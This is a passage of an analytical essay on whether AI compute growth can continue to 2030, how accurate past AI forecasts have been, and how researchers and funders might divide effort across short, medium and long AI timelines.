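Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. They have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but are building only 5.6 GW. The IEA thinks on-site gas plants could supply 15–27 GW by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the 120 GW that the agency expects all data centers to add by then. Batteries can also help if they let a data center draw less from the grid when demand is high.

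How tightly power will limit compute depends on whose forecast is right. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that AI data centers will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, their compute could then grow by a factor of

3 × 1.4⁵ ≈ 16,

or 1.7-fold a year. A forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI is higher. It has US power capacity for AI rising from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, which would allow about 2.2-fold growth a year. Neither is enough for the current 2.5-fold.

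Recent construction has been faster than both forecasts imply. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in the two years to September 2026, reaching 17 GW. The agency thinks growth could exceed its projection after the next few years, once investment has eased the shortages.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip consists of logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply them with data. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while logic dies did not.

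The IEA expects both shortages to last for some years, so they are already part of the 2.5-fold trend and need not slow it further. New high-end memory takes one to two years to deliver, much less than a turbine, but manufacturers fear having too much capacity later, so they are expanding existing factories rather than building many new ones. If packaging and memory catch up by about 2028, logic dies could become the limit, because new chip factories and ASML's machines may not be built fast enough.

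### Training data

Data will probably become a limit later than power or chips. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and expected it to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. Epoch AI estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, after allowing for quality and repeated use.

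If the low end of that range is right, training data could run short soon. Training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and the largest disclosed ones held about 40 trillion tokens in 2025. At that pace they would reach the low end, 400 trillion, in late 2027 and the high end, 20 quadrillion, in 2031. Solutions that models produce during reinforcement learning can relieve a shortage, but mainly in fields where answers can be checked.

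### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

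Such votes can stop a local project at once, but they affect world supply only when many projects fail and companies cannot move them. UBS has warned that government pauses could endanger about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028. Even if the whole world added 30% less compute that year, the total would still double and supply would fall only about three months behind, though repeated pauses would delay it further.

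Companies could win some support by paying for the grid upgrades they need. The IEA has not yet found a clear link between data center growth and electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A data center can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share, but it can raise them if it needs costly upgrades. Companies can also build abroad. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than half as many as Hyperion.

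### Two earlier estimates for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030. It calculated a separate ceiling for each limit.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible training run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
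| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | not applicable | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Latency is a limit because each training step must finish before the next can start, so beyond some point, more chips cannot make a run finish sooner. Epoch AI concluded that a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was likely feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

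Progress has roughly matched that estimate so far. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI. Compute therefore grew about fourfold a year, as the study assumed, and at that pace a run would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute in late 2029. Companies now publish little about their training, so larger runs may already exist. The power estimate has also held up. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November 2026 as having about 1.04 GW for its computing hardware, and the largest one under construction should have 2.26 GW in 2028.

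Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, also found that growth could continue until 2030. It projected that the largest models of that year would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. Its projection that the world's installed chips would grow 2.3-fold a year has proved slightly too low.

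The study's growth rates for training compute and installed chip capacity are hard to sustain together. Training compute would grow 4- to 5-fold a year, and a single run already used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity grows 2.3-fold, one run would need about 70% of the world's AI chips after five years. Longer runs and faster growth in supply would reduce that share, but the calculation suggests that growth in training compute will have to slow around 2030 even if nothing goes wrong with supply.

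### China's different limits

China has abundant energy but too few good chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power and computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of what Colossus 2 has, and Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt.

The main shortage is in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects Chinese production to reduce that ratio to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. More power stations would do little to close that gap, and a pause on data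 centers in the United States would not affect Huawei's chip supply.

### When growth could slow

The date depends on total supply and on the labs' share of it. The table compares two hypothetical cases. In both, the labs start with 25% of world compute at the end of 2025 and try to grow their compute 3.5-fold a year. In the first, chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. In the second, spending levels off at $1.1 trillion in 2027, as analysts expect, and after that only better chips raise the computing power sold each year.

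| Year | Supply growth, sales keep growing | Labs' share at year-end | Supply growth, spending levels off | Labs' share at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7-fold | 33% | 2.7-fold | 33% |
| 2027 | 2.6-fold | 45% | 2.2-fold | 53% |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 62% | 1.7-fold | over 100%, so impossible |
| 2029 | 2.5-fold | 87% | 1.5-fold | – |

World supply could therefore slow in 2027, but the leading labs would probably not have to slow before 2028. If sales keep growing, the labs could hold their pace until 2029 or 2030. The IEA's electricity projection is closer to the later dates, while recent construction is closer to the earlier ones. Unless financing fails or governments intervene, supply data give little support to forecasts of a sharp slowdown for the labs before 2028.

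If models' time horizons grow in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about five and a half months in the first case and about a year in the second. Orders placed in 2027 for memory and electrical transformers should give an early indication of which case is closer, because much of that equipment will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

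## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasts of a slowdown or an intelligence explosion deserve more weight if earlier forecasts of AI came true, but many did not. Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s overestimated how quickly AI would progress, and most forecasters in recent years have underestimated it.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of AI's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program first proved a well-known open conjecture by itself in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, both almost 30 years late. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before the end of the century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected AI to be largely solved within a generation. All four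 were judging from a few programs that worked on small puzzles, and they had no measure of how quickly those programs were improving.

### Eighteen months of slow forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). Todd also used a December 2024 survey in which the research project AI Impacts questioned AI researchers who had published at leading conferences.

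| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
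| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most but still far too low. One reason was that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous months would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

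LEAP's own figures support the general point but not the whole ranking. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The survey opened on April 20, when the record was 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or

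8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months per doubling.

That is almost exactly the pace of 2019 to 2024, although horizons had been doubling about every four months since then. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which fits the faster pace. But the record was still about three hours in September, so the slower forecast may still be close.

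The panel's longer-range forecasts are harder to defend. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even if it doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

On mathematics, LEAP's experts did much better than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Their median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, which is high enough that one early success doesn't prove the median expert wrong. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and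 Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Company leaders and bold predictions

Todd suggests that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Sixteen months later, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to a company statement cited in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The prediction had nearly come true at one company that was unusually eager to use AI.

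Bolder predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September and counted only one as a success, the prediction of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The website selects the most attention-getting predictions, so their record is probably worse than that of ordinary forecasts.

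Forecasters who extrapolate the newest trend to avoid being too slow can end up being too fast. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year, and would overtake world GDP in early 2028 if that continued. At that rate, annualized revenue would have risen from $47 billion in May to about $143 billion by mid-August. Anthropic's actual annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $68 billion.

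### Forecasters who were about right

Some forecasters did expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for a set of real programming problems (88%, against a result of 81%).

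The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, while the survey was still open. Forecasts for the end of 2025 made before that result had a median below 24%, and later forecasts were much higher, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

These forecasters were much worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

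Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now, whether they expected fast or slow progress. Larger effects may still come. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts thought the fastest AI scenarios could bring US growth not seen since the Second World War and lower labor force participation.

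### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how quickly each measure moves in reality with how quickly it moves in the scenario. If something took twice as long as it did in the scenario, its pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

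The individual grades varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on the same set of programming problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the actual lead was at most about two months.

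By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's. Revenue was now far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was most clearly wrong about politics. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI had become no more prominent in the survey the group used to track public attention.

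This is a good record for such a detailed story, but the group chose the measures and how to average them. Its February figure of 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven of them concern compute. The grade for time horizons was 104% or 66%, depending on whether the scenario's prediction is taken from its underlying model or from a published graph that contained an error.

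Later evidence can also reverse a grade. In February and August, the group thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate for Anthropic, if correct, put that speedup five months ahead of the scenario. The predicted dates for the most important part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research and becomes superintelligent, have not yet arrived.

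Another ambitious forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, has a similar record. It predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

### How far the dates have moved

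In four surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
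|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Most of the change came after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The newest answers are two years old and predate most of the progress that Todd scored. The change also may not reflect steady learning, because an older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts put the even-odds date between 2040 and 2050, roughly where researchers put it now.

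People who study AI timelines have moved their forecasts further. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the date to 2040. By late 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to replace researchers in 2027, and even Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are for different milestones, but a typical date in this group has moved from around mid-century to between 2027 and 2040.

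LEAP's experts have moved less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Their median date for AGI was 2050, but that figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

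Filling in the rest of the curve using the experts' 75% date of 2065 gives a 50% chance by about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers.

If forecasters used all the evidence they had, nobody could predict which way their next revision would go. Researchers' predicted dates have moved earlier three times in a row. This suggests that researchers react too slowly to evidence, though three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that many individual forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier.

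Some forecasters overreact instead. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones during 2026.

### Why recent accuracy may not carry over

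Forecasting next year's test scores accurately is weak evidence that someone is also right about the date of transformative AI. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted 2025's results about equally well, so those results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline. People can agree on what an AI will score on a benchmark and still disagree about how relevant that score is to running a company or a laboratory.

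Tests of longer-term forecasts are only beginning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* that it cannot study how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years until the questions for 2030 have answers.

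Todd's list also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. FrontierMath, programming contests, time horizons and the Millennium Prize problem all depended partly on whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. If the errors in n forecasts have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent forecasts. For five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Someone who guessed one trend correctly would look right five times, and so might deserve little extra trust about a different question, such as how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

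Changing definitions make it hard to build a long record of forecast accuracy. The 421 forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question has no answer. The meaning of "AGI" is even less stable. LEAP defines it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labor. Other definitions include physical work or set no limit on cost.

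The wording of a survey question can change forecasts of AI progress more than several years of news does. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, but they did not give the same odds for the automation of every occupation until 2098. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found a gap of 69 years in the 2023 survey. The 2054 date for solving an open mathematics problem is similarly strange, because it comes 12 years after the date for machines that outperform mathematicians at everything.

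The survey results also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) shows how much judgment this requires in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and combines the answers into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 2024 survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and it probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less.

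The Forecasting Research Institute misread a question in its own LEAP survey and revised its first report after a reader, titotal, pointed out the mistake, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict what the panel would later judge, not how likely an event was.

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have been useful if people revised them when a new model came out. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive deserve much less trust. A forecaster's record on benchmarks gives little reason to trust their date for transformative AI, so the reasoning behind the date matters more.

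### A forecast from duration alone

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last when only its age is known. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that his visit probably did not come at a special moment in its history. There was then a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another 2.7 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

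The present technical expansion began in 2012, so it is 14 years old. If today is three quarters of the way through, the expansion has a third of its age left, or 14/3 ≈ 4.7 years. If today is only a quarter of the way through, it has three times its age left, or 42 years. Gott's rule therefore gives a 50% chance that it will end between about 2031 and 2068. The chance that it lasts at least T more years is

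14 / (14 + T),

which is 82% for three years, 50% for 14 years and 22% for 50 years.

The rule assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the expansion's life. That is doubtful, because people ask how long a boom will last when something unusual is happening, such as a leap in ability or a fall in share prices. The rule also ignores all other evidence, including how quickly companies can build chip factories. The result also depends on the starting point. The investment expansion that followed ChatGPT is only four years old, so the rule gives it a 50% range of 1.3 to 12 more years and a 57% chance of lasting at least three more.

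A better statistical estimate would use the lengths of earlier AI booms, but there are only two. By the usual dating, the first lasted about 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, and the second about seven, from 1980 to 1987. Their average length is 12.5 years, but if a boom has the same chance of ending every year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 4.5 to 103 years. If Thomas Haigh is right that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, there has been only one completed boom, which lasted 31 years, and the interval widens to between 8 and about 1,200 years.

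## How to spend money and effort when the date is uncertain

Past forecasts and the lengths of earlier booms are little help in predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but utilities must order power plants and students must choose their degrees now. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. A broad timeline is a probability distribution that gives serious weight to dates decades apart.

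### The case for broad timelines

Ord's main reason for not being confident in a narrow range of years is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who is almost certain of such a range has to assume that equally capable people with other views are nearly all wrong. Someone who trusts three experts equally should average their probabilities rather than choose one expert's estimate. If the experts give 60%, 30% and 10% for arrival before 2030, the average is 33%.

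Many individual experts also spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by US presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The next term was the most likely, but by this forecast a government that planned only for that term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

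Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. In July he still gave 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

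Ord warns policymakers not to treat such a wide range as permission to do whatever they like. It would be a mistake to choose the most convenient date because the experts cannot disprove it. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. It would also be a mistake to wait until the experts agree, because they probably won't until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

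Ord recommends hedging by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. AI safety specialists already hedge a lot, and he suspects that some have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when experts have seen different evidence, and employees of AI companies have seen much more than outsiders. But those employees also have more to gain from the boom, and access to more evidence does not remove the uncertainty. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

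### Should the evidence of autumn 2026 narrow the range?

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before changed many forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the estimate strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI was speeding up research more than he had expected and was improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Forecasts of when AI can do AI research should therefore move earlier by more than forecasts of when AI transforms the world.

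Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier and reports that most people even in AI safety expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Naam, by contrast, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply.

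Ord's distribution put about 15% on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2029. For a rough estimate of how far METR's findings should change that, suppose they were three times as likely if it arrives by then as if it arrives later. The odds of arrival by then rise from 15:85 to 45:85, so the probability rises from 15% to 35%. If the later years keep their relative weights, the median moves from 2038 to about 2035, and there is still a 38% chance of arrival after 2038.

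To reach even odds for arrival by 2029, this person would have to think the findings 5.7 times as likely if arrival comes by then as if it comes later. One company's results are weak support for a ratio that high, given that METR's own range is 1.3 to 3. The distribution's peak should become earlier and higher, but its tail should stay long.

Even the boldest forecast leaves a large chance that top-expert AI will arrive after 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028, but they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which planners cannot take for granted. A 25% chance of a slowdown that moves the date past 2027 would lower a 50% forecast to about 38%.

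### Weighting each timeline by probability and leverage

The most likely timeline is not always the best one to prepare for. Leverage is how much good a given amount of effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Preparing for a timeline is worth, on average,

probability × leverage.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor work out the leverage part in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, they split leverage into two factors:

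leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

The second factor is easy to forget. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or an engineered pandemic then ruins the future anyway.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The units do not matter, because only the relative sizes affect the result.

| Timeline | Probability | Risk reduction | Value of the future | Product | Weight |
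|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 40% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 50% |
| Long | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 11% |

Short and long timelines are equally likely here, but the short one gets almost four times the weight. Suppose new evidence changes the probabilities of short, medium and long timelines to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The products become 1.80, 0.84 and 0.08, and the weights 66%, 31% and 3%. Someone who made that change in November 2026 would have good reason to move effort toward short timelines, but almost a third of the weight would stay on the medium one.

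Nobody has tested the numbers that go into such a table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor object that no validated method underlies estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They add that a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom to the public, and that it cannot do so with someone's guess. They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey of experts.

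Their objection applies even more strongly to estimates of leverage than to estimates of dates, because nobody will ever observe how much risk a project removed. It is a good reason not to base a law on the 40% in the table. But a charity or a researcher still has to choose, and choosing without numbers only hides the guesses. They can at least check whether other plausible numbers would lead to the same choice.

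### What MacAskill and Taylor found

MacAskill and Taylor estimated the value of the future as the chance of a near-best outcome if AI does not take over. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with influence have good values, and that they go on to reason and cooperate well. For 2027, Taylor's numbers give

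0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21.

| Chance of a near-best future if AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

(The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

MacAskill is far more pessimistic, mainly because he sees only a 14% to 20% chance, depending on the date, that people with good enough values will have influence. Both still rate 2035 highest, about 30% to 50% above 2027. In 2027, a sudden jump in AI ability could let one company or government seize power. They think that by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead in AI, and they expect power to be more concentrated if China leads.

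On these estimates, if AI is equally likely to automate research in 2027 or 2035, a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. But MacAskill and Taylor warn that they might have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day, so their ranking is weak evidence and their method is the more useful part of their work.

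Other work, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, is useful only if AI does not take over. Its leverage is the improvement it makes times the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance were 60% on a short timeline and 80% on a long one, the same improvement would have a third more leverage on the long one. MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely on long timelines, because people would have more time to prepare and AI would probably improve less suddenly. They tentatively advise people who do this work to plan for timelines longer than ten years.

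### Which work suits which date

| Timeline | Work that gains most from it |
|---|---|
| Short (2027) | Safety and policy work inside AI companies; detailed plans that use existing techniques |
| Medium (2035) | Outreach to students; support for junior politicians; policy work in middle-sized countries |
| Long (2045) | An AI safety community in China; new research fields; work on how to govern well after AI has transformed the economy |

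Policy work with the US government can pay off on any of these dates.

There are good general reasons to prioritize preparing for short timelines. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to help, so each person's work counts for more. It is also easier to plan for a world that looks like today's. And if 2027 passes uneventfully, people who prepared for it can move to slower projects, whereas someone in the first year of a ten-year project cannot finish it quickly if timelines turn out to be short.

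Some slow projects cannot wait. An international treaty may need many steps in sequence, and a movement grows as members recruit others. Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. It took 17 years to grow past 10,000 members, and more money could not have produced all that growth in the last two years.

Which arrival date to prepare for also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, because extra effort changes little when success or failure is almost certain. Someone who thinks people will probably manage AI well may see most of the danger in a very early arrival, and so prepare for that. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AI arrives soon may prepare for a later arrival, because they see a real chance of success only then.

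### Why researchers and funders should aim at different dates

If the timeline is short, each researcher who already understands the problem matters a great deal, because such people can start today, there are few of them, and there is no time to train more. Money is less useful in that case. Organizations would first have to hire people and start projects, so MacAskill and Taylor doubt that they could put tens of billions of dollars to good use before the end of 2027.

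Funders gain from having more time. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Nine years of such growth would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. If AI improves gradually, funders may also be able to pay for AI systems to do research, which would let them spend far more without searching for scarce experts. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise experienced researchers and policymakers to focus on the early end of a 2-to-10-year range and funders to focus on the later end.

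In January 2026, the short timeline left almost two years to prepare, until the end of 2027. Now, in December, it leaves a little more than one. The autumn's evidence made the short timeline more likely, but an 18-month project started now would finish too late to help if it comes true.

A person can use the same reasoning to judge a single slow project. If p is the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project pays off, and the project is then worthless, it must be

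1 / (1 − p)

times as good as a quick alternative. Ord applied this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He saw a 20% chance that AI would arrive first, so the book had to be 1.25 times as good as something quicker. At 50% the factor is 2, and at 80% it is 5. Because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, Ord guesses that the best option survives this discount about half the time when it takes five to ten years to pay off.

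This leaves out one advantage of quick work, which Ord acknowledges. Few people work on AI safety now, so an hour of work today may do more good than an hour in 2031, regardless of when AI arrives. If an hour today does twice as much good, the book has to be 2.5 times as good.

### From weights to a budget

Diminishing returns favor splitting money across timelines. The first dollars spent on a timeline usually pay for the best projects, and later ones pay for weaker projects. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the best plan would be to spend everything on the timeline with the highest weight.

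A common assumption is that each doubling of spending on a timeline adds the same benefit. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to w/x, where w is the timeline's weight and x is the money already spent on it. A funder does best when this ratio is equal for all timelines, which happens when the budget shares match the weights (40%, 50% and 11% in the first example). If returns diminish more slowly, so that benefit grows with the square root of spending, the best shares are 38%, 59% and 3%, a more uneven split that still funds all three timelines.

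A small funder should look at what everyone else is doing, not divide its own money this way. Suppose that other funders already spend 80% on short timelines, 15% on medium ones and 5% on long ones. With the first set of weights, an extra dollar for the medium timeline does

(50/15) / (40/80) ≈ 6.7 times

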